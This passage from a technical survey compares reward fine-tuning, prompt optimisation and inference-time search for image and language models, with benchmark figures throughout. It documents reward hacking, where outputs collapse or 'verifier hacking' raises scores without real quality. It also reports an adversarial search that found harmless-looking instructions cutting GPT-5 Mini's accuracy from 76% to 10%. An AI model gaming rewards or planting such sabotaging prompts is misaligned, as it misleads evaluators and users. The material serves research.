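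The score of 0.95 may overstate the improvement because the same detector supplied the reward during training and the grade afterwards. Liu and colleagues kept the test prompts out of the training set, so the model had not memorised them, but it could still have learned to produce images that the detector scores highly, whether or not they match the prompt. Some of the improvement did carry over to a different benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, where the score for placing objects correctly in the plane of the picture rose from 0.285 to 0.545.

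### Dividing the credit among the steps

Flow-GRPO inherits DDPO's weakness of giving every step on a path the same credit. In *TempFlow-GRPO*, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step affects the reward. They added noise at a single step, ran the rest of the sampler deterministically, and looked at how much the final reward varied. It varied a lot when the noise was in the first few steps, which settle the layout, and hardly at all when it was in the last few.

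Their training method uses the same technique. Several paths start from the same seed and stay identical up to a chosen step, where each receives different noise. They then continue deterministically. Any difference in reward among these paths must come from the noise at that step, so the method can assign all the credit to it. The method also gives more weight to the early, noisy steps. In the plain version of the algorithm, the late steps dominate the gradient because a small σₜ makes the bell curve narrow and its log-probability very sensitive to changes in the network.

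After 3,800 training steps, TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.97 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 0.88. Most of the advantage seems to come from the weighting, which alone raised the score at 1,200 steps from 0.82 to 0.92.

Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on the same problem since mid-2025. One method they describe, DenseGRPO, has the network predict the finished picture at every step, as ReFL does, and credits each step with the change in the predicted picture's reward.

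### Learning from finished pictures only

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid step probabilities altogether. They go back to the ordinary training procedure, which adds noise to a finished picture and has the network predict the velocity, and they let the reward decide whether the network should move towards a picture or away from it. The program first converts each reward into a number r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image that is average for its group. If v is the correct velocity for the noised picture, v_old the prediction of the model that generated it, and v_θ that of the model in training, the simplest version of the loss is

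r · ‖v_θ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖(2v_old − v_θ) − v‖².

For the best images, r is 1 and only the first term remains, which is ordinary training on a good example. For the worst, r is 0 and only the second term remains, which contains the new prediction reflected about the old one. Pulling this reflection towards a bad image pushes the new prediction the opposite way. At r = 0.5 the two pulls balance, and v_θ stays at v_old.

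This loss doesn't depend on the path that led to the image, so training can use any sampler, including fast deterministic ones, and needs to keep only the finished images and their rewards. The same is true of reward-weighted regression, but that method can only imitate good images more or less strongly. Pushing the model away from bad images appears to be essential here, since rewards collapsed almost immediately when Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, which does this. They note that language models can be trained quite well on good outputs alone.

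DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 on GenEval within about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The DiffusionNFT paper gives a starting score of 0.24, which makes the improvement look larger than it is, because that is the original model's score without classifier-free guidance. People normally use the model with guidance, which raises its score to 0.63. The trained model does not need guidance, so each sampling step takes one prediction instead of two.

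Other methods also work around the missing probabilities. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), FPO keeps the clipped objective but replaces the probability ratio with a quantity computed from the ordinary training loss. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that learn an average velocity over a stretch of the path instead of the velocity at a single point.

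### The distribution that training aims for

All these methods can raise a reward past the point where the outputs are any good, and the KL penalty is the most common protection. The exact solution that Passaro and colleagues give for the best trade-off between reward and penalty follows from a short calculation. Write p₀ for the original distribution and α for the strength of the penalty. The quantity to maximise is

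E_p[r] − α · E_p[log(p/p₀)] = −α · E_p[ log( p / (p₀ · exp(r/α)) ) ].

The product p₀ · exp(r/α) is not a probability distribution, because it need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a distribution q, and the expression becomes

α · log Z − α · KL(p ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p equals q. The best possible model therefore generates outputs with probability

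q(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z.

Suppose a generator of molecules produces a mediocre kind with reward 0.5 in 99% of cases and a good kind with reward 0.9 in the remaining 1%. With α = 0.1, the odds of the good kind grow by a factor of exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, and its share rises to 36%. With α = 0.05, its share rises to 97%. A third kind that the original model never produces still has a share of zero for any α.

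### Molecules, proteins and DNA

That last property is a drawback if the goal is something entirely new, but it is useful in chemistry and biology. A protein of 237 amino acids has about 10³⁰⁸ possible sequences, and a 200-letter stretch of DNA has about 10¹²⁰. Only a tiny fraction of these resemble anything that works in nature. A generator trained on natural examples has learned roughly which ones do, and tilting its distribution by exp(r/α) favors high rewards while keeping to sequences of that kind.

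These generators may take no text. The goal is a measured property, such as how brightly a protein glows, and a prompt cannot express it, at least until someone builds a model with an input for that property.

Measuring the property can be slow because each candidate may need a laboratory experiment. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces SEIKO, a method designed to need few measurements. In each round, the current generator produces a batch of candidates, and the laboratory (or a stand-in for it) measures them. SEIKO then fits a reward model r̂ to all the measurements so far, together with an estimate ĝ of how uncertain r̂ is about each candidate. Finally, it fine-tunes the generator on r̂ + ĝ without any new measurements.

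The bonus ĝ steers the generator toward candidates where the reward model's predictions are uncertain. One version trains several reward models on random resamples of the data and uses the highest prediction. Another adds a bonus that grows as a candidate's features differ more from those of earlier candidates. Because r̂ and ĝ are neural networks or simple functions of one, fine-tuning can backpropagate through the sampler as DRaFT does, even though the laboratory experiment that measures the true reward is not differentiable.

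A learned reward model is unreliable for designs unlike any in its data, and a generator that simply chased high predictions could end up producing impossible molecules. SEIKO guards against this with two KL penalties, one relative to the original generator, with strength α, and one relative to the generator from the previous round, with strength β. The exact solution for round i is

pᵢ ∝ exp( (r̂ + ĝ)/(α + β) ) · pᵢ₋₁^(β/(α+β)) · p₀^(α/(α+β)).

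With β = 0 and no bonus, this is the earlier tilted distribution with r̂ in place of the true reward. Since p₀ is a factor in every round, a molecule with zero probability under the original generator keeps zero probability. This guarantee holds for the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates, and it does not rule out invalid molecules that the original generator already makes.

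Uehara and colleagues also prove that SEIKO's average performance over the rounds falls short of any competing generator's by at most twice the average uncertainty ĝ of the candidates SEIKO generates. Performance here includes the penalty for leaving the original distribution. Under common assumptions, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds.

The experiments used trained predictors in place of laboratory measurements. For green fluorescent protein, with 2,000 measurements in four rounds, the better version of SEIKO reached an average fluorescence score of 3.87. A generator fine-tuned on a reward model trained on a single initial batch of the same size reached 3.66, and an improved form of DDPO with a KL penalty reached 3.63. For small molecules, the reward was a standard score of how much a molecule resembles a drug. With 10,000 measurements, SEIKO reached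 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the single-batch generator and 0.76 for the DDPO variant.

The comparison with the single batch supports measuring in rounds. It is harder to tell how much the safeguards contribute. A "greedy" version without the bonus and the previous-round penalty reached only 0.72 on molecules, but this result doesn't separate their effects. The main results also report reward and diversity, not the share of valid molecules, so they test the protection against impossible designs only indirectly.

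If a generator takes no text prompt, the alternative to fine-tuning is to search over its samples. Uehara and colleagues compared SEIKO with one such method, which steers the sampler with a model trained on the first batch of measurements and scored 0.73 on molecules. They did not compare it with the simplest search, which is to generate a very large number of molecules with the original model, rank them with r̂ and send only the best to the laboratory. Generating a molecule on a computer is usually far cheaper than measuring one, so that comparison would show more clearly what changing the weights adds.

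## The case for better prompts

Before anyone changes a model's weights, a user can try rewording the prompt. The case for better prompts is that many failures come from the wording, and that a program can find wording that works. *ConceptMix++* (Gan, Tinaz et al., 2025) shows two prompts for the same scene, which includes four cows, a glass texture and a tiny rose. The image generator draws the scene correctly from one prompt and fails completely with the other. Someone who had tried only the second prompt would conclude that the model needed more training.

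### One loop of prompt search

Gan's group built such a program. It starts with a list of requirements, such as an object, a colour and a position, and a prompt that GPT-4o wrote from the list. The image generator makes a picture from the prompt. GPT-4o then answers a yes-or-no question about the picture for each requirement, and the program multiplies the probabilities that GPT-4o assigns to "yes".

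If the three values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the score is their product, 0.16. A new wording that raises the last value to 0.4 raises the score to 0.32. A pass-or-fail score would probably be zero both times, so the search would have no sign of progress. The program stores each prompt with its score and GPT-4o's comments. GPT-4o then uses this history to write the next prompt, and the loop repeats.

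For prompts with four requirements, rewriting the prompts raised the average score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.351 to 0.512, and that of DALL·E 3 from 0.460 to 0.605. Counting hardly improved, perhaps because there are few other ways to say "four". Running more than about five rounds did not reliably help, since later prompts may suit the particular images generated during the search. GPT-4o both wrote the prompts and graded the results, so some of the gain may be specific to its judgement. Simply picking the best of five pictures from the original Stable Diffusion prompts gave an average score of 0.595, higher than that of a single picture from the improved prompts.

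A search can also stop after one revision. In *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) split the prompt into small claims and use a vision-language model to mark each one as correct, absent or wrong in the first picture. Their program, TARA, chooses a repair based on the type of error. It rewrites the prompt to address a wrong count by giving the number as a word and a digit and specifying that the objects stand apart, and it puts the exact text in quotation marks to address an illegible sign. It renders one new picture and keeps it only if more claims are correct than in the first.

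On DSG, a benchmark built from such claims, this raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 61.7% to 69.9%. The same judge picks the better of the two pictures and measures the accuracy, which biases the result in the method's favour. Four other judges still ranked TARA above the best rival prompt optimiser.

### One template for 45 animals

Clark and colleagues, who developed DRaFT to fine-tune weights, also ran a semi-automated search for better prompts. They scored various wordings with the LAION aesthetic predictor and kept the best, which was "A stunning beautiful oil painting of a" followed by the animal's name and "cinematic lighting, golden hour light". They used this template for all 45 animals.

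The template's score is plotted beside the learning curves of the fine-tuned models, but no number is given for it. A fixed phrase has a fixed average score, while fine-tuning can keep raising the score. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. The trained models' pictures improved at first, but the models later collapsed to very similar images that scored higher without being better. The template also forces one style on every animal, though a user who doesn't want an oil painting can see which words to delete.

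The paper doesn't report how many wordings the group tried, so this is hard to call a full test of prompt search. Still, it is a concrete example of useful wording carrying over from one animal to another.

### Rewriters, trained and untrained

Unlike a template, which adds the same words every time, a rewriter is a language model that expands each user's prompt differently. The best-known early example is Promptist, which Hao, Chi and colleagues introduced in 2022. They trained it first on examples and then with reinforcement learning to make pictures more attractive while preserving what the user asked for, and they left the image generator unchanged. Training took 80 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, according to Kim and colleagues, but afterwards anyone could use the rewriter on new prompts.

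Promptist learned to add style phrases to prompts. To a plain request for a car on a road, it added the names of two painters and "Trending on artstation". Such phrases can raise an aesthetic score but distract from the content. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Promptist lowered the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DSG from 61.7% to 55.0%. A trained rewriter therefore depends on its reward much as a fine-tuned image model does, and a developer who changes the reward may have to retrain the rewriter.

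Kim's group avoided this with RATTPO, which searches using scores alone. Existing search programs usually give the language model a description of the reward, for example that it favours accurate rendering of every object. When the researchers removed this description, a standard search needed about twice as many prompts to reach the same score. RATTPO replaces the missing description with four guesses per round, based on a comparison of the best and worst prompts so far.

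After 160 prompts, the average ImageReward on fresh seeds had risen from 0.813 to 1.191. A search with a handwritten description reached 1.184, so the guesses could fully replace the description. Paraphrasing the prompt 160 times and keeping the best version reached 1.062, about two-thirds of the improvement. Paraphrasing also achieved about four-fifths of the improvement on DSG. Much of the benefit of prompt search may come just from trying many wordings, so every more elaborate method should be compared with paraphrasing.

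Prompts that RATTPO found using ImageReward also improved a score that the search had not used, raising the average on a newer version of the Human Preference Score from 0.260 to 0.279. An automatic check found no case in which RATTPO had changed the style, objects or counts that the user asked for. Unlike Promptist, though, RATTPO starts a new search for each user prompt, so it has to try another 160 candidates each time.

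### Training the rewriter together with the image model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRL*, trained an image model together with a small language model that rewrites its prompts. For each prompt, the system makes a group of eight images, two from the user's own words and six from the language model's rewrites. It scores all eight and compares them within the group, as in Flow-GRPO. It then updates the image model with all eight results and the language model with only the six that used its rewrites. No gradient passes between the two models.

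The GenEval scores roughly show what each part contributes. RePrompt, in the second row, is an earlier method that trains only a rewriter.

| What training changes | GenEval |
|---|---|
| Nothing (FLUX.1-dev) | 0.66 |
| The rewriter only (RePrompt) | 0.76 |
| The image model only (Flow-GRPO) | 0.92 |
| Both, with the rewriter switched off afterwards | 0.94 |
| Both, with the rewriter in use | 0.97 |

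The Flow-GRPO experiments described earlier started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the third row is probably not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, better wording alone fixed some of the model's errors, while fine-tuning fixed most of them. The evidence on this benchmark therefore favors fine-tuning.

The same experiments also showed a weakness in training the weights alone. Wang and colleagues had another language model reword the GenEval prompts without changing their meaning. The original Stable Diffusion 3 improved slightly with the new wording, from 0.58 to 0.63, but Flow-GRPO fell from 0.92 to 0.81 and DiffusionNFT from 0.88 to 0.77. Part of what these two models had learned was tied to the phrasing of the training prompts. They still scored well above the original model, but their benchmark scores overstate how well they work for users who phrase prompts differently.

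Rewriting the prompts during training also made training more efficient. Recent image models produce nearly the same picture for a given prompt whatever the seed, so a policy gradient has little to compare. Varying the wording restores some variety. With the rewriter, training reached Flow-GRPO's final GenEval reward using about half as many images.

Keeping some of the user's own prompts in the group was essential. With the rewriter off, the image model scored 0.77 if one of the eight prompts in the group had been the user's own, and 0.94 if two had been. The researchers explain that a lone original prompt nearly always lost to the rewritten ones, so training kept pushing the model away from it.

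### GEPA

The most striking result in favour of prompts comes from a paper on language models, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). *GEPA* argues that a single number is a poor summary of a failed attempt. A language model leaves a written record of its reasoning and searches, and the program that grades it often produces text too, such as an error message. GRPO reduces all of this to a score, whereas in GEPA a language model reads this text and rewrites the prompt.

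In each round, the program picks a candidate set of instructions and runs it on three training examples. A language model receives the instructions, the full record of these attempts, the scores and any written feedback, and proposes a revision. The program runs the revised version on the same three examples. If the average score improves, the program adds the new version to the pool of candidates and tests it on a separate validation set.

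In HotpotQA, a system has to find several documents to answer a question. One instruction for this task started as little more than a request to write a search query from the question and a summary of what the first search had found. The final version is a page of advice, which includes looking for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

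GEPA sometimes revises a candidate that doesn't have the best average, because a search that always revises the best one tends to get stuck. Suppose candidate A solves the first three of four validation problems, B solves only the fourth, and C solves only the first. GEPA drops C because A also solves the first problem. It keeps B, which may contain a useful idea that A lacks, but picks A three times as often for the next revision. On four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the original instructions, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate.

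The main experiment used Qwen3 8B, an open language model, on six tasks. The comparison method was GRPO, which trained the model's weights on 24,000 rollouts, each a complete attempt at an example with its score. The table gives test scores in per cent.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer: finding the documents to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
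| PUPA: getting outside help without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench: obeying exact rules about the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math: mathematics problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average. The paper's headline figures of "up to 20%" and "up to 35x fewer rollouts" describe the best cases. The basic form of GEPA had its largest lead over GRPO, 19 points, on HotpotQA. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best instructions after 678 rollouts. Its full searches took 3,936 rollouts per task on average, about a sixth as many as GRPO, and used most of them to check candidates on the validation set. The count excludes calls to the language model that writes the revisions.

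### How strong was the GRPO baseline?

Agrawal and colleagues tuned GRPO by hand, trying several learning rates, KL strengths and gradient limits, and used the validation set to decide when to stop training. Most runs trained LoRA matrices of rank 16, which might have held GRPO back, but they also trained all the weights on a version of HoVer and found a similar gap.

Still, there are signs that GRPO could have done better. It improved HotpotQA by only one point and made IFBench slightly worse. The paper notes that other GRPO projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. An experiment that stops at 24,000 shows which method learns faster, but not which would end up ahead with more rollouts.

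More than nine-tenths of GEPA's average advantage comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On both, the written feedback lists the relevant documents the system failed to find, whereas GRPO receives only a score. GEPA therefore had more information as well as a different way of learning. The extra information is a real advantage wherever such feedback exists. The results on IFBench and the two mathematics tasks are much less certain. IFBench has 294 test questions, so a difference of under three points could easily be chance, and AIME has only 30 problems.

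Image rewards usually consist of a score without an explanation. When Kim and colleagues adapted GEPA to image prompts and gave it only scores, it did worse than paraphrase-and-pick on three of four rewards. The result comes from a single adaptation by the developers of a competing method, but it is consistent with the idea that GEPA depends on written feedback.

### When a search cannot tell good instructions from bad

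Later work on language models found that prompt optimisation helps on some tasks but not others. In *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), choosing a smaller Qwen model's instructions with either GEPA or reinforcement learning improved its performance on IFBench, but neither method helped on AIME.

The explanation is statistical. Take one problem and N sets of instructions, with true success rates p₁ to p_N and average p̄. The program estimates each rate from M answers. The expected variance of the N estimates is

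(N − 1)/N² · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)².

The first term is noise, because the same instructions can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. The second term is the real difference between the instructions. If two sets succeed 20% and 80% of the time, a few answers from each are enough to tell them apart. At 50% and 52%, the program needs about 5,000 answers from each before the difference is twice its standard error. IFBench resembles the first case and AIME the second.

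Adding training problems can make it harder to identify better instructions. Instructions that help with one mathematics problem may hurt on another, so the candidates' average scores become similar. Gao and colleagues therefore kept only the two AIME problems on which the candidates differed most. Instructions found with these two problems also improved results on other mathematics benchmarks and on a larger model.

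Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine ways of choosing what a language model sees before it revises a prompt. They used a search modelled on GEPA, with Qwen3.5-9B and five datasets. Showing the model only failures gave the largest average gain, 8 points, but nearly all of that came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the same strategy lost 3 points.

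In their HotpotQA experiment, six of the nine prompt searches found nothing better than the starting prompt, and the best one raised accuracy from 37.6% to 45.3%. The documents were fixed in advance, so the prompt affected only how the model read them. In GEPA's version of the task, the instructions also determined what the system searched for, and accuracy rose by 20 points. A better prompt seems to help most when it can change the steps a system takes, and a text-to-image model has fewer steps to change.

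Prompt optimisation and fine-tuning on a reward can be used together. The GRPO code in the GEPA experiments came from a 2025 project by Ziems and colleagues on combining policy gradients with prompt optimisation, and PromptRL does something similar for images.

### Vectors for what words cannot name

A user who wants pictures of one particular toy, with its own chipped paint and crooked ear, won't get them from any ordinary description. Textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and learns a vector for it from three to five photographs. The method uses the ordinary training procedure, with captions such as "a photo of S*", but leaves the network frozen and adjusts only the vector v behind S*:

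v* = argmin_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c(v))‖².

Here ε_θ is the frozen network and c(v) is the encoded caption. Afterwards the user can use S* like any other noun, as in "an oil painting of S* on a beach". This is prompt tuning with a single vector, but the goal comes from example pictures instead of a reward.

DreamBooth, which Ruiz and colleagues published the same year, starts from the same few photographs and changes the network's weights. It links the object to a rare word followed by the object's category, such as "dog". Training only on these photographs might make the model draw every dog as this one, so DreamBooth also trains on pictures of other dogs that the original model generated.

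DreamBooth usually reproduces the object more faithfully than textual inversion. The vector that textual inversion learns can only use features the network can already draw, while the weights that DreamBooth changes can store details that were not in the original training data. DreamBooth's changes take up much more storage, however. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, textual inversion learns 768 numbers, which fit in about 3 kilobytes, while DreamBooth in its original form changes hundreds of millions.

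Learned vectors can also be trained to increase a reward, as in the method by Ye's group. Clark and colleagues tried a variant that used a small network to produce vectors for the prediction the sampler normally makes without a prompt. They optimised these vectors and the guidance strength by backpropagating through the sampler, but found little improvement at large scale. Theorems about soft prompts address the separate question of whether some vector could in principle produce any desired output.

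### Access, readability and reversal

Written prompts work on models whose weights the user cannot access. Gan's group improved DALL·E 3 this way, and GEPA raised the average of GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model from OpenAI, from 53.0% to 65.2% on the same six tasks. Prompts can also move from one model to another. Instructions that GEPA found with Qwen3 8B brought GPT-4.1 Mini to 62.0% without any changes, and Gan and colleagues found that prompts optimised for DALL·E 3 worked almost as well on Stable Diffusion 3.5 as prompts optimised for that model. LoRA matrices and learned vectors fit only the model they were trained for, and training learned vectors requires access to the model's gradients.

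A person can also read a prompt and see what the search found. The phrase "cinematic lighting, golden hour light" shows what the aesthetic predictor scores highly. If the same preference were trained into a model's weights, a person could see it only in the pictures. However, readable instructions can have effects that nobody would guess. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems without contradicting the task. The search added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a request for a particular answer format. Accuracy dropped from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the format's placeholder instead of filling in its answer.

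If a prompt has bad side effects, the user can delete it and immediately get the original model back. The user can also remove a LoRA unless someone has merged its matrices into the weights, so easy reversal is mainly an advantage over full fine-tuning. But a prompt is still easier to correct in part, since a user who likes the lighting and dislikes the oil paint can remove just the two words that caused the oil paint.

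## The case for searching while sampling

Even with a fixed prompt and fixed weights, a model produces a different picture from each seed, and some are much better than others. For Gan's group, picking the best of five pictures helped more than rewriting the prompt. The third approach leaves the prompt and the model unchanged and uses extra computation to choose among the pictures the model can already make. The reward guides this choice instead of the training, and researchers in this area usually call a reward used this way a verifier.

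Using the extra computation to search for better noise keeps helping for longer than using it to add sampling steps for a single picture. The benefit of more steps levels off after a few dozen, according to *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N needs only a score for each finished picture, which can be a file size or the output of a neural network. It takes N times as much compute as generating one picture, plus the scoring.

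How much it helps depends on how often the model already succeeds. If a share s of its pictures are right and the verifier always recognises them, the chance of getting a right one is

1 − (1 − s)^N.

When s is 20%, sampling four pictures raises the chance of at least one success to 59%, and sampling sixteen raises it to 97%. When s is 1%, sampling sixteen pictures raises it only to 15%.

Best-of-N also changes the distribution of outputs in a simple way. If F(x) is the share of the model's pictures that score lower than x, and ties are rare, the new distribution is

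p_N(x) = N · F(x)^(N−1) · p₀(x).

With N = 16, best-of-N makes a picture that beats 99% of the others about 14 times as likely, while an average one is almost never selected. No picture can become more than N times as likely. This cap limits how far best-of-N can exploit a flaw in the reward, but also how much it can raise the chance of a rare success.

Ma's group tested best-of-N with FLUX.1-dev, a flow model, on 200 varied prompts, using 2,880 network evaluations per prompt, enough for 96 pictures. With ImageReward as the verifier, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.97 to 1.58, and the average grade from a language model rose from 84.3 to 87.1 out of 100. With the aesthetic predictor as the verifier, the aesthetic score rose from 5.79 to 6.38, but the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Ma's group calls this verifier hacking.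 It was much milder than the collapse that Clark and colleagues saw after long training. Ma's group attributes the difference to the fact that every picture still comes from the unchanged model.

On T2I-CompBench, using ImageReward to choose the best of 64 pictures per prompt raised the score for spatial relations from 0.243 to 0.315. Training with Flow-GRPO produced a gain on object positions more than three times as large, though it started from a different model. Best-of-N is apparently less effective than training at getting object positions right.

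Search can also make up for a smaller model. With search, PixArt-Σ matched or beat a single picture from the much larger FLUX on four measures, using about a tenth of the computation. Three of those measures were also used to pick the pictures, but the independent language-model grade rose too, to 85.6.

### Searching over the noise

Best-of-N draws each seed without using the scores of earlier ones. Zero-order search uses those scores to choose which noise to try next. It starts from one random noise, generates pictures from a few slightly altered copies, moves to the copy whose picture scores highest, and repeats. Like best-of-N, it needs no derivative. With N copies, K rounds and T sampling steps, it takes about N·K·T network evaluations.

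Ma's group also tried a search over sampling paths. It stops several pictures part-way, adds different fresh noise to each, runs the sampler a little further and keeps the most promising results. Neither this path search nor zero-order search beat best-of-N on the FLUX prompts. With the same 2,880 evaluations and ImageReward as the verifier, best-of-N reached 1.58, zero-order search 1.50 and the path search 1.49. This is probably because both searches use many of their evaluations to improve a mediocre start, while best-of-N keeps trying new ones. Staying close to the start did preserve more variety among the pictures in experiments on ImageNet.

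A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step offers many more choices. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) chooses the noise separately at each step. In each round, the program tries four candidates, some close to the current best and some completely new, and the network predicts the finished picture for each. The candidate with the best predicted picture becomes the starting point for the next round. After twenty rounds, the sampler moves to the next step.

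For pictures of 64 by 64 pixels and 18 sampling steps, this takes 1,440 network evaluations, enough to generate 80 ordinary pictures. The reward was the probability that an image classifier gave to the requested category. It averaged 0.38 for ordinary samples, 0.55 for best-of-4 and 0.99 for the new search. But best-of-4 used only a twentieth of the new search's computation, and the experiment did not include best-of-80. Zero-order search with as much computation as the new search reached 0.63, so trying completely new noise clearly helped.

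The method can also reduce file size. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it blurred the pictures, shrank or hid the subject and switched to a cartoon style, much as DDPO had done by changing the weights. When the search took large steps, it sometimes moved far from the noise a sampler would normally draw and produced a picture of a single colour. Keeping the weights fixed therefore gives less protection when a search can alter the noise.

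Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) search a flow model this way in *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing*. They first make its sampler random, in the same general way as Flow-GRPO. They also give each step a quota of candidates. As soon as a candidate looks better than the current best, the sampler moves on and saves the unused quota for later steps.

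### Dropping weak candidates early

Best-of-N finishes every picture, even one whose layout was wrong from the start. A search can avoid this by scoring the same one-jump prediction of the finished picture that ReFL uses in training. For a flow model with noisy state xₜ and predicted velocity v, the prediction is

x̂₀ = xₜ − t·v.

This preview takes no extra network evaluation, only decoding and scoring.

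*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) uses the previews to drop weak seeds. In its standard setting, eight seeds run for the first quarter of the steps, the best four run for the second quarter, and the best two run to the end. This takes as much computation as generating 8 × ¼ + 4 × ¼ + 2 × ½ = 4 full pictures. The method doesn't need the reward's derivative, but the reward has to give sensible scores to blurry previews.

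They compared this method with seven others, using ImageReward to guide the search and, for each prompt, as much computation as it takes to generate four pictures. The table shows GenEval scores for six of the eight methods. Feynman–Kac steering keeps a constant number of unfinished pictures and at intervals replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. The copies then develop differently because the sampler adds noise.

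| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary picture | 0.434 | 0.529 | 0.713 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.542 | 0.629 | 0.747 |
| Feynman–Kac steering | 0.531 | 0.627 | 0.742 |
| Noise trajectory search | 0.478 | 0.580 | 0.699 |
| Rollover budget forcing | 0.520 | 0.618 | 0.738 |
| Breadth-first tree search | 0.564 | 0.636 | 0.747 |
| Progressive seed pruning | 0.574 | 0.645 | 0.747 |

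Most of the gain comes from drawing four pictures. Pruning adds 3.2 points on the oldest model, 1.6 on the next and nothing on the newest. Human raters gave it a small lead on all three, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 the lead was only five or six pictures out of 553. The team that developed pruning ran all the rival methods itself, and its budget of four pictures is far below the 80 that Ramesh and Mardani used. The comparison shows that noise trajectory search is a poor choice for small budgets, but it doesn't test large ones.

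Pruning took 13.7 seconds per prompt on Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 12.5 for best-of-4, because of the extra decoding and scoring. *Flash-BoN* (2026) points out that comparisons at equal computation usually leave out the verifier's computation. The omission matters little for a small verifier such as ImageReward but could matter a lot for a large vision-language model.

The same procedure can choose among prompts. Guimarães and Perona fixed the seed, had ChatGPT write several versions of each prompt, and pruned the versions partway through sampling. This raised Stable Diffusion XL's GenEval score from 0.501 to 0.604, so early previews could also reduce the compute needed for prompt search.

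Pruning may have failed to help on the newest model because ImageReward misjudges unfinished pictures. In *Keystone*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one right and one wrong. For counting prompts, ImageReward ranked the right picture higher in 52% of pairs from previews at step 8 of 40, hardly better than chance. Their own judge, an existing model that answers questions about images, did so in 86%. It is given specific questions such as "Are there exactly four bananas?", and a candidate's score is that of its weakest answer.

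The layout was therefore already visible at step 8. When Fan's group changed the noise at a single step of a random sampler, the final verdict changed much more often if that step was one of the first two than if it was in the middle. This agrees with He and colleagues' measurements.

One of the searches in *Keystone* first checks a single preview and finishes that picture if the score is high enough. Otherwise it draws more previews and finishes only the best. Each preview takes 8 steps and finishing a picture takes another 32, so with eight candidates an easy prompt takes 40 steps and a hard one takes 96, compared with 320 for best-of-8. On GenEval, both this search and a pruning search were more accurate than best-of-8 with any of the usual verifiers, and used less than half the generator's computation, not counting the judge's. The judge's questions follow GenEval's categories, and it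 applies GenEval's own rule for positions, which probably helps on this benchmark. However, the advantage persisted on average across four generators and three benchmarks.

Early pruning suits goals that depend on layout. Aesthetic quality depends more on fine detail that appears late in sampling, and Guimarães and Perona expect early pruning to improve it less.

### Following the reward's gradient

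If the reward is differentiable, a program can calculate how to change an unfinished image to raise its reward, instead of generating images until a good one turns up. Classifier guidance, an early version of this idea, needs a scoring network trained on noisy images. Universal guidance, which Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids that requirement by scoring the predicted clean image at each step and using the gradient to guide the sampler.

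Black and colleagues compared DDPO with universal guidance, which needs no training, on aesthetic scores for the prompt "wolf". Over 50 pictures, universal guidance averaged 6.14, compared with 5.95 for the original model and 6.63 for DDPO. It took almost two minutes per picture, against four seconds for ordinary sampling. They tested only one prompt because guidance was so slow. They also used guidance settings recommended for a different task, style transfer.

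The original model could have generated thirty images of wolves in two minutes. The standard error of 0.03 implies that individual scores varied by about 0.2 around the mean. If they roughly followed a bell curve, the best of thirty would average about 6.4, well above guidance but still below DDPO. This rough estimate suggests that universal guidance was a weak example of a search method even in 2023.

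Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, apply the gradient to the starting noise instead. Their method, DOODL, generates a picture, traces the reward's gradient back through all the sampling steps to the starting noise, adjusts that noise and generates again. It scores finished pictures, which avoids the problem of blurry previews, but both the reward and the sampler must be differentiable.

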